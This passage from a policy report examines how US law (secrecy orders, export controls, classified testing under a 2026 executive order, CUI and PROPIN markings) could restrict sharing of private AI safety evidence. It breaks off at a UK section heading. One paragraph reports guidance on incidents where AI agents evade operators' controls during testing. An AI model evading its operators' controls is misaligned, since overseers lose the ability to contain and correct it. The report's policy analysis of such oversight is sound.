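It would be hard to justify classifying the score, because the score alone would help nobody build a weapon, though an official could argue that even the score is data "concerning" weapon design. The regulations also forbid officials to classify information that relates solely to public health and safety. That rule could help a company defend a general finding about the model's risks against classification, but it would not protect the transcript.

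A developer would be wise to keep the transcript and the expert's notes in a separate file from the start. It could then show outside reviewers the rest of the report without first removing weapon data. The Act does not cover biological weapons, chemical weapons or hacking, so most other safety evidence is unaffected.

### Secrecy orders on patent applications

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 applies to a much wider range of technology, but only if someone applies for a patent. *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (Nestor, 2026) explains the process. Patent office staff compare each application with a list of sensitive subjects and send possible matches to the relevant agency, such as the Navy or the Energy Department. If the agency concludes that disclosure would harm national security, the patent office issues a secrecy order and withholds the patent.

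Inventors can't easily predict which applications will attract attention, because the current list is classified. A 1971 edition included chemical warfare agents, but also solar generators and inflatable boats.

A November 2025 notice in the Federal Register describes three types of order. One restricts exports, another requires people to protect the application like any other classified document, and a general order covers the remaining cases. Each lasts for a year, and the government can renew it if an agency says the national interest still requires secrecy.

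The orders can cover inventions that a company developed entirely with its own money. They bind the inventor and anyone else who knows about the invention. People who deliberately break an order face a fine and up to two years in prison, and may lose the patent and any right to compensation. An inventor can ask the government to lift the order and appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, but arguing against an order is hard without knowing the reasons for it.

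At the end of fiscal year 2024, 6,471 secrecy orders were in force, according to patent office figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. The Federation of American Scientists (2016) reported 5,680 eight years earlier. *Your patent sucks*, the transcript of a video about patents, gives 6,543 for fiscal year 2025, but it is a weaker source.

Private inventors receive few of these orders. They received 25 new ones in fiscal year 2023, none in 2024 and, according to the video transcript, 18 in 2025. These numbers do not show how many of the older orders still in force cover private inventions.

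Inventors can claim compensation in two ways. Once their application otherwise qualifies for a patent, they can ask the agency that requested the order for compensation, even while the order is in force, and sue if it refuses. Or they can wait until the government lifts the order and grants the patent, then go directly to court. But a 1980 congressional report found the right to compensation "more illusory than real". In 2015, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy*, the Air Force settled a claim over a secrecy order for $63,000. The inventors, Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic, had developed a way to protect aircraft from heat-seeking missiles.

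A company that never files a patent application avoids this review, because the patent office has nothing to examine. This is an easy choice for many AI developers, because a patent application must explain an invention well enough for another specialist to make and use it, and the patent office normally publishes that explanation. A developer with a valuable training method may prefer to keep it a trade secret anyway.

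Even if a developer files a patent application, it will usually contain little safety evidence, because test results and incident logs are not inventions. A new method for monitoring a model might be an invention, though, and a secrecy order on it would also bind any outside reviewers who had learned about it. They could not discuss the method, even if the company wanted them to explain its weaknesses.

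### Export controls

Export controls restrict information without classifying it. Americans can generally share it with each other, but they may need a licence to send it abroad or show it to a foreign national in the United States. Permanent residents don't count as foreign nationals for this purpose. The Commerce Department controls civilian technology with military uses, and the State Department controls military technology, including technical data about it. Deliberate violations can lead to 20 years in prison. Companies receive no compensation for business they lose because of the controls.

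In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The rule did not cover models whose weights anyone can download. In May 2025, shortly before most companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. As a result, officials were enforcing no export control specific to model weights. The department could change this at short notice because it can issue export rules without the usual public consultation.

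Other controls can still apply to weights and technical data. A company may need a licence if it knows that the recipient will use its technology for weapons of mass destruction or for certain military purposes. Control lists can also cover specific technical data, so a developer may need a licence to send a foreign laboratory a test transcript that explains how to produce a controlled pathogen. A report that only gives the model's score is much less likely to need one.

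In outside review, the controls mainly affect foreign reviewers. A developer might have to get a licence before showing a controlled file to the UK's AI Security Institute or to a foreign national at METR. An American at METR could read the same file without a licence or a security clearance.

The Commerce Department's export controls generally do not cover technology that is already public, so a company may be free to publish a document that it could not lawfully send privately to one foreign customer. The State Department is stricter about releasing military data, so a developer that wants to avoid secrecy problems by publishing everything should first check which department's rules apply.

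### The disputes over cryptography

The closest precedent for a government trying to restrict private safety research is the late-1970s dispute over cryptography, the science of making and breaking codes. University researchers had started to publish powerful new codes, and the NSA, which intercepts foreign communications, worried that other countries would use them. The government did not own the research, and no law made it secret from the start.

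Officials first tried to use laws Congress had written for other purposes. In 1977 an NSA employee, who said he was writing as a private citizen, warned an engineering association that presenting cryptography papers at an international conference could violate export controls. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received a secrecy order on an encryption device he had applied to patent the year before. The order kept him from discussing his own research freely. The university protested publicly, and the government withdrew the order within about two months.

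The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then tried to reach an agreement with the researchers. In 1981 a study group that included academics and an NSA representative recommended that researchers send papers to the agency before publication. The agency could ask for changes, but researchers did not have to make them. Davida, a member of the group, opposed the plan. Some researchers took part anyway, and the agency reportedly objected to very few papers.

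A similar arrangement could work for some safety evidence. A developer or an outside reviewer could send the government a report on a model's biological skills, and officials could suggest removing dangerous steps before publication. This would be quick and would not require a new law, but it would have no effect on a company that refused to take part.

However, AI developers have different incentives from academic cryptographers. Davida and his colleagues wanted to publish and had to be persuaded to accept some secrecy. A developer may be happy to keep an embarrassing report secret, and a government request would give it an excuse. A voluntary system would therefore need to record what officials had asked the company to remove.

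Conflicts over cryptography continued in the 1990s, when the government required export licences for encryption software. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) discusses a case brought by Daniel Bernstein, who wanted to publish an encryption program he had written as an academic project. A federal court agreed that his source code, the version of a program that people can read, was a form of speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), an appeals court also held that the First Amendment protects source code, but said judges should consider what the code does as well as what it expresses. The Supreme Court has never settled whether source code is protected speech.

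### What Congress would have to enact

Most safety evidence is outside the nuclear and patent laws, and export controls do not classify it. Congress would probably need to pass a new law to make this evidence secret as soon as a developer creates it. Mark and Scher argue that courts would expect clear authorization from Congress for a decision with such large economic and political effects. They also doubt that the president could use the Defense Production Act, because Congress intended that law to secure supplies for national defence, not to keep research secret.

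The new law would need to settle at least the following points:

- **What it covers.** "AI safety information" would be far too broad. Congress could instead name specific content, such as working instructions for biological weapons or undisclosed methods for attacking essential infrastructure.
- **When the secrecy begins.** The information could be secret from creation, like Restricted Data, or only after a senior official had reviewed it. The second option would give companies clearer notice.
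- **Whom it binds.** The law would have to say whether it applied only to the developer or also to outside reviewers and people who discovered the same information independently.
- **How companies submit information.** Officials can't review a report that they don't know exists, so developers would need a duty to report certain findings and a deadline for the government's answer.
- **How the secrecy ends.** The law could include an expiry date, a right to go to court while the restriction was in force, and compensation.

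Congress would also need to let the responsible agency act quickly. Mark and Scher estimate that White House review of a major regulation can take up to 90 days before public consultation and another 90 afterwards. With a consultation of 30 to 60 days, the process could take seven or eight months, not counting the time to write the rules. By then a developer might have released a new model. There are exceptions for military matters and emergencies, and Congress could create another for AI.

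### The free speech objection

A law that stops people from publishing information is a prior restraint, which US courts normally consider unconstitutional. Mark and Scher think classifying private AI research would clearly be a prior restraint. The government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

In the Pentagon Papers case, the government could not justify stopping newspapers from publishing its own classified documents. Nestor asks how it could then justify silencing a private inventor whose information never came from the government.

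Supporters of a new law could reply that the Supreme Court has accepted some exceptions. In *Near v. Minnesota* in 1931, it said the government could prevent the publication of troop locations in wartime. Precise instructions for releasing a deadly pathogen might be comparable. Several justices in the Pentagon Papers case also noted that Congress had not authorized the injunction. A new statute could explicitly authorize such injunctions.

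Another possible reply is that AI models are not speech. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that people write to train models, but not the weights, which are instructions for a machine. This argument might help the government control weights, but it would not help much with safety reports, which people write for other people to read.

A report that a widely used product is dangerous concerns the public, whoever wrote it, though the government could also argue that company research deserves less protection than academic research. A narrow ban on publishing weapon instructions might survive in court, but a ban on publishing safety test results would be much harder to defend, especially if it stopped people from learning that a model was unsafe.

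Companies would also need a realistic chance to challenge the restriction. The Damnjanovics argued that the secrecy order violated their right to free speech, but the court held that they could no longer bring that claim because the government had already lifted the order. A challenge to an order still in force may fail because the government can claim that the case would reveal state secrets. Nestor suggests preserving the right to sue after an order ends and improving the procedures for cases where the information is still secret.

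### The property objection

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that this requirement can cover trade secrets. Monsanto, a chemical company, had given the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data in order to sell pesticides. The agency wanted to use the data when it considered competitors' applications and to disclose some of it to the public.

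The Court decided that this could be a taking if Monsanto had submitted the data between 1972 and 1978, when the law promised confidentiality. It rejected the claim for data submitted after 1978, because Monsanto knew by then how the agency might use it and still chose to submit it in return for permission to sell its products. Even where there was a taking, the company could normally ask only for money and could not stop the agency from using the data.

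The case is a close match for safety evidence. The important difference is that Monsanto complained that the government would reveal its secrets, whereas classification would keep a developer's secrets from competitors. The developer would lose because it could not use the information freely. For example, it might be unable to license a safety method to another company or show customers the results of an independent test.

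A court would probably consider how much money the company had lost and what it could reasonably have expected. A developer that created its evidence before the law existed would have a stronger claim than one that built a model afterwards. Congress could also make disclosure to the government a condition of releasing a powerful model, as it did with pesticides. That would weaken a claim about the government's use of the evidence, but it would not necessarily allow the government to stop the company from using its own copy.

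Congress could answer the objection by promising to pay for any losses. These losses would be hard to calculate because nobody knows what a secret method would have earned if the company had been free to sell it. The bill could be very large if the government classified a leading developer's training or monitoring methods. It would be much smaller if the law covered only dangerous instructions, because the company should not be selling those.

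## Classified government testing of private AI models

Evidence about a private model can become classified under existing law if the developer lets the government test the model. The model is unclassified, but the testers bring questions, threat data and benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks that measure what a model can do) that are often already classified. Any result that would reveal this material is classified too. US nuclear specialists began testing Anthropic's models in a top secret setting in 2024, and in June 2026 President Trump ordered a classified process for measuring models' hacking skills.

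### How a result inherits its classification

Suppose the NSA wants to test the model from the earlier example, which can break into water plants' control systems. NSA staff write 40 hacking tasks based on what US intelligence knows about one foreign group, and an official with the right authority classifies them. The tasks meet the ownership condition because the government wrote them. The developer delivers a copy of the model to a secure facility, and the staff run the tasks there.

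Derivative classification covers generating classified information in a new form as well as paraphrasing it, so it can apply to the model's answers even though they did not exist when the official classified the tasks. If a transcript shows the model attacking a replica of one particular pump controller, a reader can work out that the foreign group targets that controller. The tester must therefore give the transcript the same marking as the task.

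An agency normally writes a classification guide for such a project, listing the facts that staff must treat as secret and the level of each. The government has not published a guide for its real cyber benchmark, so this table applies the general rules to the hypothetical one:

| Item | Likely status | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own copy of the model | Unclassified | The government did not produce it and has no authority over it |
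| The 40 tasks and the threat data | Classified | An official classified them before the test |
| Transcript of an attempt | Classified | It shows the task |
| Result for one task | Depends on the description | "Task 17: failed" reveals almost nothing, but naming the target reveals the subject |
| Total score | Uncertain | It could help someone work out a secret pass mark |
| A flaw the model found in commercial software | Uncertain | It may be an ordinary bug, or one that intelligence staff already knew about |
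| The developer's own hacking tests | Unclassified | They use none of the government's material |

Staff will probably protect the computer that holds the facility's copy of the model as classified equipment, since its logs contain the classified test tasks. If they also retrain the copy on classified data, its new weights may contain secrets that a user could extract, and the agency would have good reason to classify those weights. None of this changes the version on the company's servers.

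After the test, company employees with clearances may read the classified findings if the government agrees that they need them. Other employees get an unclassified summary, which might include only the finding that the model helps too readily with attacks on industrial equipment. An engineer working from the summary can strengthen the model's refusals, but only another government test can check the fix against the tasks that exposed the problem.

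Cleared employees know more about the government's tests than their uncleared colleagues, but they are limited in how they can use that knowledge. They can't describe a classified task in the company's ordinary bug reports or explain it to an uncleared colleague. If they write an internal test that closely imitates the task, that test may be classified too. Officials must separate secret information from the rest whenever practicable, which helps somewhat, but the usefulness of the unclassified part depends largely on how much effort the agency puts into separating it.

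### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to build the testing system with other agencies. Section 3(a) requires a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes that determination after consulting other officials, including the head of CISA and the National Cyber Director, who advises the president on cybersecurity.

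The order contains no public definition of a covered frontier model. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that a developer may therefore not know in advance whether its model meets the threshold. The public also had no chance to comment on the criteria, although it usually can comment on a federal standard. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises having the same agency lead the work on the standard and decide which models meet it.

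Keeping the threshold secret from developers could be difficult, because section 3(b)(i) lets them ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. Suppose a company submits three successive versions and learns that only the third is covered. It can compare the second and third versions on its own unclassified hacking tests and estimate the threshold. The estimate would be better if officials also disclosed the scores. Officials could respond by telling companies less. Section 3(a) requires them to share assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", so a developer that takes part has no guaranteed right to a detailed result.

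Under Section 3(b)(ii), a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", organizations that get the model early so that they can improve their defences. The public release may come later. The access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The section does not direct anyone to classify the model or the documents that come with it.

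The order therefore protects the government's benchmark through classification and the developer's secrets through negotiated terms. Ropes & Gray advises companies to examine these terms closely before taking part, because the order leaves the details open. The order does not settle who may read the developer's files, when the agency must return or delete them, or whether the agency may classify its copies, so a careful developer would want the terms to cover these points. It would also want to know whether the nondisclosure terms restrict the company as well as the government. If they do, the company might be unable to show an outside reviewer even the unclassified results.

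A covered model does not itself become classified, as another part of the order shows. Under Section 2(c)(iii), officials must make it easier for operators of critical infrastructure to use cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The order's examples are rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, which will rarely employ anyone with a clearance. A hospital's technicians could use a model without being allowed to read the test that put it in the covered category.

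Some results could also reach the public as software patches. Section 2(d) creates a clearinghouse in which agencies and companies find and confirm software flaws and distribute patches. If a model discovers an unknown flaw during a government test, officials could report it to the software's maker, whose customers would receive the patch without learning how the model found the flaw. The order does not require this, and an intelligence agency might sometimes prefer to keep a flaw for its own use.

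The tests may also bring a good deal of safety evidence into government files. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) expects participating companies to face more probing questions about model architecture, training data and the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). It also warns that collecting such details in federal systems gives attackers a new target. This risk remains even if every official keeps to the agreed terms, because a thief could find several competitors' secrets in one place.

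Three days after the order, Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. It directs the Defense and Energy Departments, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA to help industry secure its data centres and advanced AI. The Congressional Research Service notes that this help could include joint testing and research. Company and government information may be harder to separate in joint work than in a test of a finished model. If company and NSA engineers design an experiment together, the government may have produced part of the result, and the company could lose control over evidence it would otherwise have produced alone.

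### How voluntary the tests are

Section 3(c) rules out using the testing provisions to create a mandatory licence or approval for new models. A company can legally release a model without offering it for review. The Congressional Research Service says the system could have gaps if major developers refuse to take part, if the definition of covered models is narrow, or if there is too little time to find the risks.

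Events later in June gave developers a reason not to refuse. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, a year after abandoning its general rule on exporting model weights. The public lost access to both models as a result, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, which it said was at the government's request. The administration cleared a broad launch in July.

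The Center for American Progress, a think tank that opposes much of the administration's policy, concludes that the programme is voluntary in name only. The Congressional Research Service also mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model, which is strong evidence of pressure on developers. The evidence of pressure to accept tests is weaker, because both events came before officials had finished the framework and neither shows that a company suffered for declining a test. Still, a developer in a weak bargaining position may accept poorer terms for its trade secrets, and these terms are its main protection under section 3(b)(ii).

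### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on 3 August that the framework for voluntary testing was complete, within the deadline. The benchmarks and thresholds are classified. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the framework itself is unclassified but unpublished. A company that holds a copy could therefore show it to an outside reviewer without a clearance, unless the company has agreed to keep it confidential. If a journalist requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, the government could not withhold it under the exemption for classified records unless an official classified it first.

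Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* cites a Politico report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reviewed a draft of the framework and sent joint comments. They wanted to continue A/B testing (comparing versions of a model during development) without government interference, and the White House agreed. Meta and Nvidia joined the three companies at a meeting with officials in August. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that open-source developers, who let anyone download their models, were largely left out of the preview.

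According to press reports, the framework applies to proprietary models with the most advanced cyber skills and excludes open models. Politico's sources also said that the review would cover only US developers' leading products, according to Semafor's *View*. The headline of *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) suggests that the NSA may want much wider access. The article followed remarks about the programme in late August by the agency's deputy director, who did not say which companies were taking part.

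Congress has also had trouble getting information. On 3 August, five Democratic senators asked the administration how it would identify risky models, whether independent experts would participate and how a developer could appeal. They requested an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. The administration could then put the tasks and threshold, which may need to stay secret, in the annex and explain the procedure, which the White House has not classified, in the unclassified answer.

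Semafor reported on 5 August that the White House did not plan to release the details, and it had still not released them by 10 September. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review or even say that one took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Sam Altman chose to disclose that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model, and he called the process "productive". Outsiders cannot tell from his statement whether the NSA director designated Astra as a covered model, what the testers found or whether OpenAI changed anything.

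The framework was still unpublished on 13 October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists uncertainties about which models the framework covers, who has access to it and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two pieces should not count as independent judgements that the system amounts to licensing.

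### The nuclear tests with Anthropic

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency responsible for US nuclear weapons, started testing Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). The company used its partnership with Amazon Web Services to prepare the model for government use. NNSA specialists then tried to make it help with dangerous nuclear work, such as developing a weapon. The pilot was to run until February 2025 and also covered the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

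Secrecy works a little differently here than in a cyber benchmark, because a model's answer to a harmless-looking question can contain Restricted Data. An expert can also reveal a secret by confirming part of an answer, so the agency must be careful with its feedback even when the company already has a similar answer on its own computers.

Anthropic did not publish the pilot's findings. It told Axios that it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organizations so they could run their own tests. The public accounts don't say how much detail Anthropic's employees received or whether any of them had clearances.

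The most useful product of the testing for Anthropic was a list of indicators that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from ordinary ones about energy, medicine or policy. The NNSA provided the list after a year of testing and, according to Anthropic, wrote it at a classification level that allowed the agency to share it with the company's team. That wording does not quite establish that the list is unclassified, but Anthropic used it to build a safety filter for a commercial product and offered to share its approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

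Anthropic turned the indicators into a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations into categories (unrelated to government classification). The NNSA could not reveal its secrets and Anthropic did not want to hand over its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on artificial ones. Anthropic generated test prompts from examples that the NNSA supplied, ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the agency. NNSA staff checked whether the classifier's scores matched the expected labels, and Anthropic revised the system and repeated the process. The validation used more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

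In this preliminary test, the classifier detected 94.8% of the nuclear weapons prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. Since all the errors were missed weapons prompts, 3.8% of the whole set equals 5.2% of the weapons prompts, which means weapons prompts made up roughly 73% of the set. If the set contained 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless.

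Eighty attempts is a small sample for a claim of no false alarms, because a true error rate of 3% could plausibly produce no errors in that many. In real use, almost all conversations are harmless, so even a low error rate can produce many false alarms. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 conversations are dangerous, and the classifier catches about 95 of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 999 harmless conversations, so fewer than one flag in ten would be correct.

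Anthropic found false alarms when it tried the classifier on some of Claude's real traffic. Events in the Middle East had led more people to discuss nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly labelled them as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own red team, which did not know it was running. Anthropic reports that the classifier performed well overall but gives no accuracy figures for real traffic.

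Anthropic can describe the test of the classifier in detail because the prompts were artificial and the company wrote the software. It has published nothing comparable about how much knowledge of nuclear weapons the models contained. An outside reviewer could check how well the classifier follows the indicators, but would need the NNSA's help to judge whether the indicators cover the right dangers.

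The project also depended on good relations between Anthropic and the government. In early 2026 Trump directed federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the defence secretary labelled the company a supply chain risk. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) pointed to possible consequences for the nuclear work. The classifier can keep running without the NNSA, but only people with access to the secrets can tell Anthropic when the indicators are out of date.

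### CAISI and Los Alamos

CAISI has a much broader testing programme. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, which signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 to test their models for national security risks before release. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements "support testing in classified environments", according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models.

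Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards, so that refusals don't hide what a model can do. Experts from other agencies can join the evaluations and give advice through the TRAINS Taskforce. This gives CAISI knowledge that a small civilian office would not have. It also makes classification more likely, because a specialist from an intelligence agency may contribute a classified question to an otherwise unclassified test.

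NIST does not say how many of the 40 evaluations took place in classified settings. An agreement that permits classified testing does not make every result secret. If a CAISI employee tests a model on public programming problems, the notes will not contain classified information carried over from the test. CAISI could run the public and classified problems as separate tests so that it could share at least one set of results with the developer's whole staff.

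In July 2024, OpenAI and Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, announced a study of whether GPT-4o could help people carry out standard laboratory tasks in biology. The tasks were harmless, and the researchers meant them to stand in for more dangerous work that needs similar skills. Harmless tasks give less direct evidence about weapons, but the results are much easier to share.

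In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for scientists at the national laboratories. OpenAI said that its researchers with security clearances would advise on safety and help review how the laboratories used the model. In this case the government was mainly a customer, but the work could still produce safety evidence. For example, if the model made a serious mistake in a weapons calculation, cleared OpenAI staff might learn about it but be unable to describe it in the company's internal risk report.

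### What reaches the public

The public has learned little from the US tests. The Congressional Research Service notes that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing. The centre published some evaluations of AI systems, but in August 2026 members of Congress began asking why these reports had suddenly stopped. In November the centre, renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), was still not publishing its research, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

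Classification alone does not explain the missing reports. CAISSI is a civilian centre, and nothing in the Associated Press account suggests that an official classified them. The article describes other problems that could have contributed. One director lost the job within days in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the centre had no permanent replacement. Its annual budget is $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that this office could alter or tone down findings, while others think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more money and influence.

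CAISSI still publishes some guidance. In October it issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents evade their operators' controls during training or testing. It wrote them with the NSA and CISA and drew partly on its experience running secure tests of frontier models, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The practices include watching for unexpected activity and confirming that an agent is contained before it resumes work. Other developers can use this advice without knowing which model escaped its controls or how, but because it lacks those details, it does not help anyone decide whether a particular model is safe.

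The UK's AI Security Institute has continued to publish results about named models. For example, it reported that Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that had prompted much of the concern in Washington about hacking, completed a simulated attack on a computer network in three of ten attempts. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. But the result shows that the model could sometimes finish the whole attack, and a hacker could not learn how to carry it out from the number alone.

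The British example shows that a government can test a private company's unreleased or restricted model and still publish a meaningful score. This is easier when the testers design their simulation to be published. The NSA might not be able to do the same with a benchmark built from intelligence, since a score might help a foreign state guess what the tasks contain or where the threshold lies. The UK institute also decides what to leave out, so readers see only part of its evidence.

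British results will remain available only if developers can keep giving the institute their models. One of Conner's open questions is whether the unpublished US framework restricts sharing with foreign governments. If it does, the public could learn less from British as well as US testing. Altman told Axios in September that close work with safety institutes in both countries would become more important as models improved, which suggests that OpenAI, at least, expected to keep working with them.

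## Government markings for sensitive but unclassified company material

US officials can't freely publish or share the safety evidence a developer gives their agency, even if it is unclassified. Agencies handle sensitive unclassified material under a separate system called Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI), which has a category for company secrets. Other governments have their own markings for such material, and some also screen the people who read it.

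The earlier example of a model that can break into water plants' control systems helps to compare these markings. Suppose the developer's report has two parts. The main text describes the model, the test method and the success rates, and contains several trade secrets. An appendix lists the steps of each attack. The developer sends a copy to a government testing body under a nondisclosure agreement and keeps the original on its own servers.

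### How the United States defines CUI

Until 2010, each US agency used its own labels for sensitive unclassified documents. President Obama's Executive Order 13556, *Controlled Unclassified Information* (White House, 2010), called this an "inefficient, confusing patchwork" that led to inconsistent protection and unnecessary obstacles to sharing. The order replaced the labels with a single public list of categories, which the National Archives maintains. If there is significant doubt about whether information belongs in the system, officials must leave it out.

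The detailed rules are in Part 2002 of Title 32 of the federal regulations, reproduced in eCFR's *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* (2016). Information is CUI if it meets two conditions:

1. The government creates or possesses it, or someone else creates or possesses it for the government.
2. A law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to control it.

Possession therefore satisfies the first condition, which makes CUI broader than classification. If CAISI has a copy of the water plant report, nobody needs to decide what "control" means or describe any damage to national security.

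An agency head's general authority to run the agency does not satisfy the second condition, so officials can't mark a file as CUI just because they want to keep it private. They also can't rely on the Freedom of Information Act's exemptions. For company secrets, the obvious basis is the Trade Secrets Act, which makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets without legal authorization.

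The definition excludes information that a company keeps in its own systems for its own purposes. The developer's original report is therefore outside CUI as long as no agency is involved. Its status is slightly less certain after the company sends a copy to CAISI, because the exclusion does not cover information "created or possessed by or for" an agency. An official could argue that CAISI now possesses the information, so the exclusion no longer covers the company's original.

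That would be strange, because the company's own copy of almost any file it shared with the government would then enter the system. A more sensible test is where the company's copy came from. The regulation also applies to companies only through contracts, grants, information-sharing agreements and similar arrangements. A developer can avoid the problem by getting CAISI to agree that the CUI rules cover only what the company receives from the government or produces for it.

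CAISI might send the developer its own notes on the model, marked as CUI. The agreement should require the company to follow the CUI rules and report any breaches. If the company stores the notes on its own computers, the agency must normally base its security requirements on a NIST standard for private systems. It can't require the company to protect those computers like a government network.

### The category for company secrets

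The relevant category is General Proprietary Business Information (PROPIN), which the National Archives still listed in March 2026. According to the Archives' *CUI Category*, it includes trade secrets, product research and development, and the performance specifications of existing and future products. The main text of the water plant report easily fits this description.

An agency can mark the first page and every later page that contains sensitive but unclassified company material "CUI" or "CUI//PROPIN". If the law behind the control sets its own handling rules, the material is "CUI Specified" and the marking changes to "CUI//SP-PROPIN". Otherwise it is "CUI Basic", and the standard rules apply. Some documents also need a warning notice. One reproduced in the Department of Defense's *General Proprietary Business Information* lets readers use trade secrets only for evaluation or under a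 financial assistance or loan agreement, so it restricts both use and disclosure.

Readers of a CUI document need a "lawful Government purpose", which means an activity within the legal authority of the federal government or of certain other bodies, such as state police. The rules for CUI Basic in the eCFR don't require a background check. Whoever shares the document must reasonably expect that the recipients are authorized to receive it and have a basic understanding of how to handle it. Federal employees go through background checks because of their jobs, not the marking.

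CAISI could therefore share the report with an outside reviewer helping it test the model, as long as the Trade Secrets Act and the nondisclosure agreement allowed this. It would normally sign a written agreement with the reviewer first. But it could not easily require every reader of its CUI to hold a security clearance. Agencies may limit circulation only with controls that the National Archives has approved, and they can't use their agreements to impose handling requirements that the CUI rules do not permit.

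The marking affects accountability less than classification does. Agencies can give CUI to Congress, the courts or the Government Accountability Office without an agreement. A journalist can request the report under the Freedom of Information Act, and the agency must disregard the marking when it decides whether an exemption applies, such as the one for trade secrets. The marking also doesn't determine whether a whistleblower may lawfully disclose information.

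Agencies must not use CUI markings to conceal illegality, negligence or embarrassing circumstances. The classification order has a similar ban, but CUI markings are easier to challenge. Anyone permitted to handle a marked document can object to the marking, anonymously if they wish, and the agency must reply. A reviewer without a clearance could therefore challenge the marking on a report about weak safeguards, although the rules create no right to sue.

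### PROPIN in intelligence documents

Intelligence agencies also use their own marking, PROPIN. The *Intelligence Community Markings System Register and Manual* (2016), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, expands it as "Caution-Proprietary Information Involved". It identifies information that a company or other private source provided on the express or implied understanding that the government would protect it as a trade secret or valuable proprietary data. The manual cites the Trade Secrets Act as the basis for the marking.

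PROPIN can appear on material at any level from Unclassified to Top Secret. It restricts who receives the information, but an official who wants to classify that information still has to meet the classification order's four conditions.

If analysts combine the water plant report with intelligence about foreign hackers, as in the earlier example, they could mark the paragraphs like this:

| Paragraph | Marking | Meaning |
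|---|---|---|
| The company's success rates | (U//PR) | Unclassified, proprietary |
| The hackers' recent activity | (S//NF) | Secret, not for foreign nationals |
| Which of the company's findings the hackers could use | (S//NF/PR) | Secret, not for foreign nationals, proprietary |

The document as a whole would be marked "SECRET//NOFORN/PROPIN", because PROPIN must appear at the top if any paragraph contains proprietary information.

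Now suppose a contractor with a Top Secret clearance works for the same agency and needs the document. The contractor can read the secret paragraph about the hackers but not the unclassified one about the success rates. Under the manual, agencies can't give PROPIN material to contractors, whatever their status within the government, unless both the company and the agency that originated the intelligence authorize it.

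The rule makes sense because contractors often compete with the companies that supply information. A developer may not want an employee of a defence contractor that builds its own AI models to read its report, even if that employee can be trusted with military secrets. The manual dates from December 2016, before intelligence agencies had switched to CUI markings, so the format may have changed since.

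### The United Kingdom

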